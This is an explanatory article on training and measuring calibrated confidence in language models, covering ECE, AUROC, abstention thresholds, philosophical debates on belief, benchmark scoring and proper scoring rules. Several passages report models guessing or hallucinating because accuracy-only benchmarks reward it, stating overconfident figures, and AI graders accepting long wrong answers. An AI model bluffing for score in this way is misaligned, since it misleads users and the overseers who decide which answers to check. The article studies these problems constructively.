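# Training AI systems for calibrated confidence and a chosen tolerance of error

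## What calibrated confidence and tolerance of error mean

A system is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The idea comes from the statistics of forecasting. When a calibrated weather forecaster predicts a 70% chance of rain, it rains on about 70% of those days. Machine learning researchers adopted this standard for classifiers (programs that sort images or documents into categories) and now apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

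No system is right every time, so its users have to decide which answers to act on. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a network that diagnoses disease and should hand the case to a doctor when its confidence is low. This only works if the network is wrong more often when its confidence is low. The developer also has to decide how much error to accept, since the only sure way to avoid wrong answers is to never answer. This is usually called "tolerance of error", although the phrase covers at least three separate decisions.

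### Calibration, discrimination and accuracy

Confidence, here and throughout, means the probability that a system assigns to its own answer being right. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration by a condition that has to hold for every confidence c between 0 and 1:

P(right | confidence = c) = c

The left-hand side is the probability that an answer is right, given that the system attached confidence c to it. If a network makes 100 predictions at 0.8 confidence, 80 of them should be correct. The condition applies to groups of answers, because whether a single answer is right or wrong doesn't show whether 0.8 was the proper confidence.

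Suppose three language models answer the same 1,000 questions, and each gets 600 right. Model A assigns 60% confidence to every answer. Model B assigns 90% to 500 answers, of which 450 are right, and 30% to the other 500, of which 150 are right. Model C assigns 95% to every answer. All three are 60% accurate, but A and B are calibrated, while C is overconfident by 35 points.

The expected calibration error (ECE) turns that gap into a score. To compute it, a researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the differences, with each bin weighted by its size:

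ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the number of answers overall. Model A fills one bin, where accuracy and confidence are both 0.60, so its ECE is 0. Model B fills two bins, and the difference is 0 in each. Model C has one bin with an accuracy of 0.60 and a confidence of 0.95, which makes 0.35. (Real systems produce many different confidences, so the result depends somewhat on how the researcher draws the bins, one of several weaknesses of the measure.)

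Model A is of little use despite its ECE of zero, because its 60% is accurate for the whole batch but doesn't identify which 400 answers are wrong. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025), a paper on eliciting confidence from language models, counts among the key limitations of ECE that a perfectly calibrated model can still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. This ability is called discrimination, and it is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains the AUROC as a bet that, when one right answer and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. The AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win.

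For A and C, every draw is a tie, so both score 0.5, no better than a coin flip. For B, 450 of the 600 right answers are in the 90% group, and 350 of the 400 wrong answers are in the 30% group. The right answer therefore has the higher confidence in about 66% of draws. Another 31% are ties, which count as half, so B's AUROC is 0.81.

| | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
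| Model A | 60% | 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 60% | 90% on half, 30% on half | 0 | 0.81 |
| Model C | 60% | 95% on every answer | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Discrimination depends only on the order of the confidences. If Model B attached 99% and 80% to its two groups instead of 90% and 30%, its AUROC would stay at 0.81 but its ECE would rise to about 0.30. A developer could fix this fairly easily by measuring how often the answers in each group are correct and relabeling the groups to match. Relabeling would also turn Model C into Model A, but it couldn't improve discrimination, because neither model identifies any group of answers as better than the rest. Proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score to a system that reports its real probability, measure calibration and discrimination together in one number.

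Model A can also lose its calibration when the mix of questions changes, a weakness that ECE doesn't measure. If 800 of the 1,000 questions in a new batch are the sort that Model B gets right 30% of the time, and the success rates within each sort stay the same, both models get 420 right. B's average confidence falls to 42%, matching its accuracy, because it assigns 30% confidence to more of its answers. A's confidence stays at 60%, so it is now 18 points overconfident, although the model hasn't changed.

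### Where the confidence of a language model comes from

Anyone measuring a language model's confidence has to choose a method. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts the methods into three families, based on token probabilities, agreement among repeated answers, and the confidence stated in the model's output.

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it computes a probability for every possible next token. A researcher can average the probabilities of the tokens in an answer and use the result as a confidence score. This score applies to one particular wording, although the same fact can be worded in many ways, and it depends heavily on the text that comes before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) measured this dependence in five open models on four sets of questions, by holding each answer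 fixed and changing only the text before it. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability. Most of the increase came with that instruction. A plausible reason is that a request for a short guess makes full sentences less likely, which leaves more probability for a short answer.

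Stated confidence is the figure or phrase the model writes, such as "80%" or "I'm fairly sure". The model generates it like any other text, so it need not match the token probabilities. It often hardly varies, as with Model C. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small instruction-tuned models (3 to 9 billion parameters) give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when a prompt simply asks for a percentage, whether the answer is right or wrong.

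To measure agreement, a researcher asks the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the output, and counts how many answers match. The intuition is that a model that has learned the answer will keep giving it. But a model can also be consistently wrong. In an example from *Mind the Generation Process* (2025), a model that answers "3" to "1 + 1" in eight of ten samples gets a confidence of 0.8.

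This happens with serious questions too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which 53 participants in a graduate computing course drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, at least 80% of gpt-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini gave less consistent answers and was slightly more accurate. These models date from 2025, so the exact figures matter less now, but an exploratory check on three Claude models, up to Opus 4.7, suggested the same pattern.

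The three readings can disagree about the same answer, and researchers disagree about which is best, perhaps partly because they take the readings in different ways. In Kim and Kang's experiment, stated confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers better than the token score did when the token score was read after the bare question (an AUROC of 0.70 against 0.57), but worse when it was read after the original prompt (0.70 against 0.76). Any claim that one reading beats another should therefore include the exact prompt.

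Combining stated confidence with agreement across runs looks more promising than choosing between them. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. On mathematics, stated confidence gave an AUROC of 0.71 from a single run and 0.81 from eight, while agreement across eight runs gave 0.79. A simple average of the two measures, using only two runs, reached 0.84, so each seems to contain information that the other lacks. Del and colleagues deliberately did not compare calibration, reasoning that stated figures are often badly scaled and that agreement among a few samples can take only a few values. Their result therefore concerns how well the scores rank answers, and the combined score would still have to be converted into a probability.

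### The stages of training

Developers train a language model in stages, and its confidence can change at each of them. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that a base model given "What is the capital of Italy?" may continue with more quiz questions, because quiz questions tend to appear together in the training text. In supervised fine-tuning, the next stage, developers train the model to imitate good responses to instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, each response receives a numerical reward, and training makes the better-rewarded behaviour more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes two main kinds of reward, those based on human preferences and "verifiable"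 rewards for tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. The stages after pre-training are together called post-training, and developers usually alternate between post-training techniques and testing.

### Three meanings of tolerance

For a developer, tolerating error can mean letting a system risk a wrong answer when it could have declined. The system can then answer a question correctly, answer it wrongly, or decline to answer. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The older model's accuracy was two points higher, but it made nearly three times as many errors. Among the questions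 each model attempted, o4-mini was right about 24% of the time and gpt-5-thinking-mini about 46%.

Which of these models is preferable depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer, which has to be judged for each use. Confidence lets a developer act on that judgement. Model B could decline whenever its confidence is 30%, which would cut its errors from 400 to 50 but also lose 150 right answers. Models A and C can only answer everything or nothing. The problem is much older than language models. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on AI agents in companies, traces the optimal rule for rejecting a case back to Chow, a pioneer of pattern recognition.

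Tolerance can also mean learning from material that has mistakes in it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) write that the text used in pre-training "inevitably contains errors and half-truths". Later stages add more mistakes when the labels are wrong or the model's attempts are misjudged. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes choosing training tasks that a program can check, so that noise from a learned reward model, a second network trained to do the judging, could not dominate the training. Clean data would not remove the need for the other kinds of tolerance. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-fitted base model will make some errors even after training on error-free text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because no pattern connects a person to a date.

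The remaining meaning is a guarantee that errors will stay below a stated rate. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) cap the share of errors that go unchecked when an expert can review a stream of AI decisions one by one. With Model B, an expert who checks the 500 answers at 30% confidence catches 350 of the 400 errors, so 12.5% go unchecked. With Model A or C, the confidence levels don't help her choose which answers to check, and she would have to check 875 at random to expect the same result.

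Anyone who makes such a promise has to specify the denominator. In the Model B example, the 50 missed errors are 12.5% of all errors, 10% of the unchecked answers and 5% of all the answers that go out, and a vendor could advertise any of these figures.

The method of Gibbs and colleagues does not require calibrated confidence. It sends every decision below a confidence threshold to the expert, spot-checks a random fraction of the others, and adjusts the threshold according to the errors it finds. Poorly calibrated confidences take up more of the expert's time, but errors still stay under the cap, at least in the long run and if there are enough errors to learn from. The basic guarantee is therefore weak for a system that rarely errs.

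### Why supervisors need confidence they can rely on

Gibbs and colleagues start from the fact that experts cannot review every decision an AI system makes. Someone has to choose which decisions to review, and the obvious way is to sort them by the system's confidence. If that confidence is misleading, experts review the wrong decisions. MIT's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, an article about a training method for calibrated confidence, argues that a model that claims to be 95% sure but is right only half the time is more dangerous than one that is merely wrong, because nothing in its answers warns the user to check elsewhere.

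Supervisors also cannot safely rely on their own impression of the work. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a study of 36 people who oversaw AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but they often failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. The number of defects they caught varied substantially from task to task, but their confidence in their own checking stayed about the same.

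## Deciding how many wrong answers to accept

To decide when a system should decline to answer, a developer has to put a number on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Usually, a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. After choosing L, the developer can calculate how confident the system should be before it answers. There is no similar way to calculate L, and philosophers were already arguing about a version of that choice in the nineteenth century.

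### The threshold rule

Suppose the system's answer has probability p of being right. Answering earns 1 point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p, so the expected score is

p − (1 − p) × L

Declining scores 0, so answering pays when this expression is above 0, which happens when p is greater than L / (1 + L). That fraction is the confidence threshold, t. A developer who starts from the threshold she wants can solve for the penalty that produces it:

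L = t / (1 − t)

Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 therefore need penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a September 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues, gives the second penalty as 2, but this is a misprint, since a penalty of 2 produces a threshold of two-thirds.) With a penalty of 9, one wrong answer cancels nine right ones, so answering only makes sense when more than nine in ten such answers are right. The penalty rises steeply as the threshold approaches 1, reaching 99 at a threshold of 0.99.

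On 28 May 2026, *Nature* published a later version of the preprint's argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). This version mostly uses an equivalent scale without negative numbers, in which a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and declining earns t. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues find this scale easier to understand, because a system that gets 75% credit for declining should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t turns this scale into the one with negative numbers, so both rank systems in the same order.

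The rule comes from pattern recognition, where Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived when a machine should reject a pattern instead of classifying it. His rule rejects as few cases as possible for a given error rate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2023) credits him with framing the problem in terms of separate penalties for misclassification and rejection. The machine should reject a case when the expected penalty for classifying it is higher than the penalty for rejecting it. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0.25 for a rejection, the machine should reject whenever its chance of error is above 25%, which is a confidence threshold of 0.75.

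Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the rejection rate at each threshold, without knowing which answers were wrong. For example, rejecting Model B's 500 answers at 30% confidence should remove 350 errors (70% of 500), which matches the actual number.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports results on remote-sensing images. Errors in the probabilities can do much more damage when a language model is overconfident. At a threshold of 0.75, Model C, which is 95% confident in every answer, answers all 1,000 questions and scores 600 − 3 × 400 = −600. Model A, which is 60% confident in every answer, declines them all and scores 0. Model B answers only the 500 questions where its confidence is 90% and scores 300. Model A avoids a loss because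 it is calibrated, and Model B makes a gain because it also discriminates between questions it is more and less likely to get right.

### How the penalty changes the ranking

Suppose two more models take a test of 100 questions. Model D answers all of them and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model E answers 60, gets 54 right and 6 wrong, and declines the other 40.

| Penalty | Threshold | Model D | Model E |
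|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 54 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 20 | 48 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −60 | 36 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −300 | 0 |

Model D gives six more right answers than Model E, but also 34 more wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point, Model D scores higher only when the penalty for a wrong answer is below 6/34, or about 0.18 points. Model E is therefore the better choice for anyone who thinks a wrong answer is at least a fifth as bad as a right answer is good.

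Model E scores 0 in the last row because its answers are right 90% of the time, which is exactly the threshold. A model that declined all 100 questions would also score 0, and with any higher penalty it would score higher than both models. To do better, Model E would have to identify which of the 60 questions it answered it was least likely to get right, and decline those.

### Believing truth and shunning error

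The British mathematician W. K. Clifford made the case for a heavy penalty in his 1877 essay *The Ethics of Belief*. He describes a shipowner who has doubts about an old ship, talks himself out of them, and sends it to sea full of emigrants. The ship sinks and the owner collects the insurance. Clifford blames him for the deaths, and would blame him just as much if the ship had arrived, because his evidence didn't justify believing it was safe. He concludes that it is always wrong to believe something on insufficient evidence, even in small matters, since people who get used to believing carelessly make their whole society credulous. He gives no figure for how much evidence is sufficient, but he accepts that people must sometimes act on probabilities too weak to justify belief.

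William James, the American philosopher and psychologist, answered Clifford in *The Will to Believe*, an 1896 lecture. James argued that anyone who wants knowledge must obey two commands, to believe truth and to shun error, and that the two can conflict. Someone who cared only about avoiding error could succeed by believing nothing. James compares Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers that it is better to stay out of battle forever than to risk a single wound. He thought that evidence could not settle how to weigh the two commands, so the weighting had to come from temperament, for Clifford as for anyone else.

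James defended believing ahead of the evidence only where the evidence cannot settle the matter and the choice is live, momentous and forced. A choice is forced when waiting amounts to choosing one side. In science, he thought, people can nearly always wait. In a scoring rule, a forced choice means that declining no longer scores 0. If declining loses D points, the confidence threshold for answering falls from L / (1 + L) to (L − D) / (1 + L). With a penalty L of 3 for a wrong answer and a loss D of 1 for declining, the threshold drops from 0.75 to 0.5. This might apply when a paramedic asks a question and has no time to look up the answer elsewhere.

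In *Gambling with Truth* (1967), the philosopher Isaac Levi gave a formula for this trade-off. He treats accepting a hypothesis as a gamble, because a more specific answer is more informative but also more likely to be false. For a question with n possible answers, his rule takes a number q between 0 and 1, which is higher for bolder people, and rules out every answer whose probability is below q/n. The person then accepts that one of the remaining answers is true. Suppose four answers have probabilities of 60%, 20%, 12% and 8%. With q at 1, the cut-off is 25% and only the first answer survives. With q at 0.5, the cut-off is 12.5% and the person accepts "the first or the second". With q at 0.25, the person rules out nothing and suspends judgement. Levi's rule therefore allows partial answers, such as saying that a birthday is in autumn when the model doesn't know the date. The three-way scoring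 of right, wrong and declined leaves these out.

Richard Pettigrew expressed James's two commands numerically in his 2016 paper *Jamesian Epistemology Formalised*. A true belief scores R, a false one scores −W, and suspending judgement scores 0. A person should believe a claim when her probability for it is above W / (R + W). Someone who fears error more has a larger W. Setting R = 1 and W = L gives the threshold rule again.

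The weight given to error affects whether to believe or assert something, but it may not affect how confident to be. In *Epistemic Utility and the "Jamesian Goal"*, Sophie Horowitz doubts that the two commands apply to degrees of confidence. Degrees of confidence need a proper scoring rule, and under any such rule a person who is 70% confident expects her best score from staying at 70%. Switching to a proper rule that penalizes bad misses more harshly therefore gives her no reason to move to 60%.

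Pettigrew applies the weight earlier, before any evidence has come in. In his account, people choose a starting probability by weighing the best possible outcome against the worst. Someone who scores herself by squared error and gives the best outcome a weight of 0.7 may start at either 70% or 30%. If she gives it a weight of a half or less, she has to start at 50%. Evidence then brings people's probabilities closer together. A finding that is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false moves a person at 70% to 96%, and a person at 50% to 91%.

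In practice, then, the weight given to error should mostly change what a system asserts, not how confident it is, though Pettigrew's exception matters where there is little evidence. Developers can therefore use one set of calibrated confidences with any penalty for error. But calibration alone doesn't determine what a system should say. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always answered wrongly and gave every answer 0% confidence would have no calibration error, and users who ignored the confidence labels would still be reading falsehoods.

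### Benchmarks that set the penalty at zero

A benchmark that counts only right answers has a penalty of 0, so its threshold is also 0, and any answer with some chance of being right beats declining. In OpenAI's post about the preprint, Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday. If it guesses 10 September it has a 1-in-365 chance of a point, and if it says "I don't know" it has none. They argue that this helps to explain why language models still make things up after post-training. Developers use benchmark scores to choose their data, their training methods and the models they release, and a model that guesses gets better scores. (This is separate from their proof that pre-training produces some errors by itself.)

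Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards in mid-2025 and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The nine include GPQA; SWE-bench, in which a model has to fix real software problems; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of fields. The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets a 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets a 5 or 6, so an honest "I don't know" could score lower than a reply containing made-up facts.

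Some tests do reward declining to answer. HELM, a large collection of evaluations, includes a bias test with many questions whose correct answer is that nobody can tell. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, but such tests rarely appear on the leaderboards that developers quote. Several benchmarks also use a language model as the grader, and these graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, which rewards bluffing even more than the scoring rules alone would.

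The survey is good evidence of how benchmarks score answers, but weaker evidence that this scoring makes models guess, because Kalai and colleagues did not compare models trained under different grading. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini despite its slightly lower accuracy on SimpleQA, which suggests that developers can resist the pressure from such scoring.

Kalai and colleagues propose keeping the existing benchmarks but stating the penalty in each question, which they call an open rubric. In the preprint, they suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, and listing the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know". When t is 0, the instruction is to make a best guess. India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT have also used penalties for wrong answers, with the marking explained in the instructions.

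Stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question also allows a single model to score best under every penalty, because it can adjust how readily it answers. When the penalty is hidden, a model that guesses when unsure scores best if the penalty is low, and one that declines to answer scores best if it is high. No model can score best in both cases unless it is always right.

### The SimpleQA experiment

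Kalai and colleagues then tested whether open rubrics would make developers more likely to adopt a known method of reducing hallucinations. They used the 4,326 short factual questions of SimpleQA and four models from 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The method is a consistency check in which the model answers the question twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and declines if they don't. Each model took the test with and without the check, first on the plain questions and then with the scoring rule attached. Where the stated penalty was 0, declining had no benefit, so the model used the check to pick the better of its two answers.

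The table gives average scores per question, without the check and then with it.

| | Penalty 0, unstated | Penalty 1, unstated | Penalty 0, stated | Penalty 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

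The check lowers every score in the first column, which shows ordinary accuracy, by 3 to 13 points. A developer who looked only at this column would drop the check, even though the scores imply that it cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the check raises every model's score, whether or not the question states the penalty.

Stating the penalty also changes how the models answer. Without any check, Grok 4 rises from 0.02 to 0.22 at a penalty of 1 when the question mentions the penalty, and GPT-5 rises from 0.05 to 0.18. Conversely, asking for a best guess raises Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by nine points and cuts its gap to GPT-5 from 12 points to 4.

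The claim that the check helps at every stated penalty needs some qualification at 0, where the gains are only one or two points and come from a different procedure, in which the check never leads the model to decline. The column supports the narrower claim that a developer can adopt the check without losing accuracy if they adapt it to the stated rule.

The models were also not very good at following the rule. They declined more often as the threshold rose, with one exception, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below 0 without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. Kalai and colleagues take this as a sign of strong overconfidence. (They ran the models on default settings and warn against treating the scores as a controlled comparison between them.)

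They also ran SimpleQA on the two smaller OpenAI models, and their figures differ somewhat from those in OpenAI's post.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

o4-mini is more accurate on plain questions, but GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate when both models have to guess, so its lower score on plain questions came from declining to answer. When GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything, its share of right answers rose by 5.8 points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9 points, which means only about 9% of the extra answers were right. By the threshold rule, declining those questions was the better choice for anyone whose threshold is above about 0.09.

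### Who chooses the penalty

In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues say the penalty for a mistake would ideally match the harm it does, but that this is impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and its users. A single penalty can't reflect how much the harm varies between questions, or between wrong answers to the same question. An invented meaning for an acronym usually does little harm, whereas a wrong figure for an elevator's capacity could be dangerous, especially if it is too high.

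Developers have not agreed on how many wrong answers to accept. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, ranks a right answer above abstaining and abstaining above a wrong answer, but doesn't specify by how much. They also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. This amounts to a confidence threshold of 50%, which they consider better than a threshold of 0 but not suitable everywhere.

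Their solution is to let whoever writes the benchmark choose the thresholds, even at random, as long as each question includes its threshold. This seems fair for a benchmark, because its purpose is to test whether a model can follow any threshold. But the range of penalties matters. Nobody would want to use a model that declines every question, but a leaderboard that used only a penalty of 9 would have ranked it above all four models in the SimpleQA experiment. Scores at several penalties, including 0, would also show how much each model knows.

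Choosing a confidence threshold is harder in real use than on a benchmark, because people who use a chatbot rarely say how confident it should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues concede this, and count closer resemblance to real use as an advantage of ordinary benchmarks. Even a model that follows stated thresholds perfectly needs a default for users who state none, and the developer has to pick it.

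No default confidence threshold suits every user. Suppose a model is 70% sure of an answer, and two people ask the same question. One is writing a pub quiz and will check the answer anyway, so a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer is about right for her. The other is a pharmacist checking a dose, for whom a penalty of 9 may be too low. With those penalties, answering is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points to the quiz writer and 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2 points to the pharmacist. With a default threshold of 0.5, the model gives the pharmacist an answer she would be better off without, and with a default of 0.9, it withholds a useful answer from the quiz writer.

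The model could instead give its answer along with the 70% and let each person decide whether to rely on it. This avoids choosing a penalty for them, but it only helps people who pay attention to the number. It can also sound absurd, as in Kalai and colleagues' example of a model saying it is 1/365 certain of somebody's birthday. A developer might reasonably combine the two approaches by having the model decline to answer below a low confidence threshold and state its confidence above it.

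## Choosing a rule for scoring confidence

If a model states its confidence honestly, each user can apply their own threshold. Developers can train a model to do this by scoring its stated confidence against the actual outcome. They have to choose the scoring rule carefully, because some rules that look fair reward exaggeration.

### A rule that rewards exaggeration

Suppose a developer pays a model q points for a right answer given with confidence q, and 1 − q points for a wrong one. High confidence pays well when the answer is right and badly when it is wrong, which seems reasonable. But if the answer has probability p of being right, the expected pay is

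pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q

When p is above one half, 2p − 1 is positive, so the expected score keeps rising as the reported confidence q increases to 1. When p is below one half, the best report is 0. At p = 0.7, honestly reporting 70% scores 0.58 points on average, while claiming certainty scores 0.70.

This rule also ranks an overconfident model above a calibrated one. Model A, which gives a calibrated 60% on every answer, scores 0.52 per question, while the overconfident Model C, which gives 95%, scores 0.59. Model B could raise its score from 0.70 to 0.80 by changing its calibrated 90% and 30% to 100% and 0%. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) describes the same effect in a learner that spreads probability over several possible answers. If its penalty is the average error of guesses drawn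 from those probabilities, it does best by putting all the probability on the most likely answer.

### Proper rules

Statisticians usually work with penalties, so that lower is better. If a rule gives the penalty L(q, right) or L(q, wrong) to an answer with confidence q, the expected penalty is

S(q, p) = p × L(q, right) + (1 − p) × L(q, wrong)

The rule is proper if S(q, p) is never lower than S(p, p), so no other report does better than the real probability. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. A rule that gives every report the same penalty is proper, but it gives no reason to report the real probability. Training therefore needs a strictly proper rule, and the two most common are the Brier score and the log loss.

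The Brier score is (1 − q)² for a right answer and q² for a wrong one. (Some papers add up the squares for both possible outcomes, which doubles every figure.) The expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

The expected penalty has slope 2(q − p) with respect to q, so it falls while q is below p, rises once q is above p, and is lowest at q = p. It also equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)², so reporting q instead of p adds (q − p)². If a model reports 90% when the real probability is 70%, its expected penalty is higher by 0.2², or 0.04.

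The log loss is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The expected penalty is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

and its slope is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)). The denominator is positive for any q between 0 and 1, so the minimum is again at q = p.

The "real probability" here depends on what the system can observe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) states that, across many cases, the forecaster with the best expected score is the one who reports the probability of the outcome given the information available. For Model A, that is 60% on every answer.

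### Penalties with and without a limit

Both rules reward honesty, but they treat confident mistakes very differently.

| Confidence in a wrong answer | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.999 | 1.00 | 6.91 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

When an answer is wrong, raising the stated confidence from 0.99 to 0.999 barely changes the Brier score, because that score can't go above 1. The same change adds 2.30 to the log loss, as does each further 9 in the confidence. One wrong answer at 100% confidence makes a model's average log loss infinite, however well it did on everything else. *Proper Calibeating* (2026), a theoretical paper on forecasting, leaves the log loss out of its main results because that loss has no upper limit.

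A bounded rule, such as the Brier score, is safer when the grader sometimes makes mistakes. If a grader wrongly rejects a right answer that a model gave at 99.99% confidence, the log loss for that answer is 9.21, about the same as for 13 answers at 50%. The Brier score is about 1, the same as for four answers at 50%. A few grading mistakes can therefore affect a model much more if it is trained with the log loss. Bounded rules also suit language models because these models often write "100%".

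The log loss is the better choice where very rare failures matter. The Brier score hardly distinguishes a confidence of 0.99 from one of 0.9999, although the first means one error in 100 answers and the second means one in 10,000. A developer can compromise by capping the confidence at, say, 0.999 before computing the log loss. The penalty for a wrong answer then can't exceed 6.91, but the loss no longer rewards the model for distinguishing between confidences above the cap.

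### Choosing which thresholds matter

The difference between the two rules can be explained exactly using the threshold rule. Multiplying that rule's points by 1 − t gives a gain of 1 − t for a right answer and a loss of t for a wrong one. Compared with the best choice in hindsight, a system then loses t whenever it gives a wrong answer and 1 − t whenever it withholds a right one.

Now suppose that many users, with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, rely on the same confidence q. If the answer is right, the users with thresholds above q miss out on it, and their average loss is

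∫ from q to 1 of (1 − t) dt = (1 − q)² / 2

If it is wrong, the users with thresholds below q accept it, and their average loss is

∫ from 0 to q of t dt = q² / 2

Doubling these gives the Brier score, as *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) shows. Weighting each threshold by 1 / (t(1 − t)) gives the log loss, because the integrals become −ln q and −ln(1 − q).

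The statistician Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that every proper rule for yes-or-no outcomes, apart from some badly behaved exceptions, is a weighted mixture of threshold losses, and that every such mixture is proper. A mixture is strictly proper if it gives some weight to every range of thresholds. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the idea back to work by Shuford and colleagues in 1966.

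Choosing a proper rule therefore means choosing the thresholds at which mistakes matter most. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log loss gives a threshold of 0.9 nearly three times the weight of 0.5, and a threshold of 0.99 about 25 times. Thresholds of 0.1 and 0.01 get the same weights as 0.9 and 0.99. A passage quoted in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes this as a value judgement, under which giving zero probability to something merely very improbable is "an unforgivable sin".

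The choice of scoring rule can determine which model ranks higher. Suppose Models F and G answer the same 1,000 questions. Each model gets 250 of the 500 hard questions right and 495 of the 500 easy ones, so each should report 50% confidence on the hard questions and 99% on the easy ones. Model F reports 60% on the hard questions and 99% on the easy ones. Model G reports 50% on the hard questions and 99.99% on the easy ones.

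| | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Model F | 0.135 | 0.385 |
| Model G | 0.130 | 0.393 |

G scores better on the Brier score and F scores better on the log loss. Both results are reasonable, because the two errors hurt different users. F's error affects only people with thresholds between 0.5 and 0.6, who will accept answers that are right half the time, while G's affects only those with thresholds between 0.99 and 0.9999. At a threshold of 0.995 the penalty for a wrong answer is 199, so on the easy questions G scores 495 − 5 × 199 = −500, while F declines them all and scores 0.

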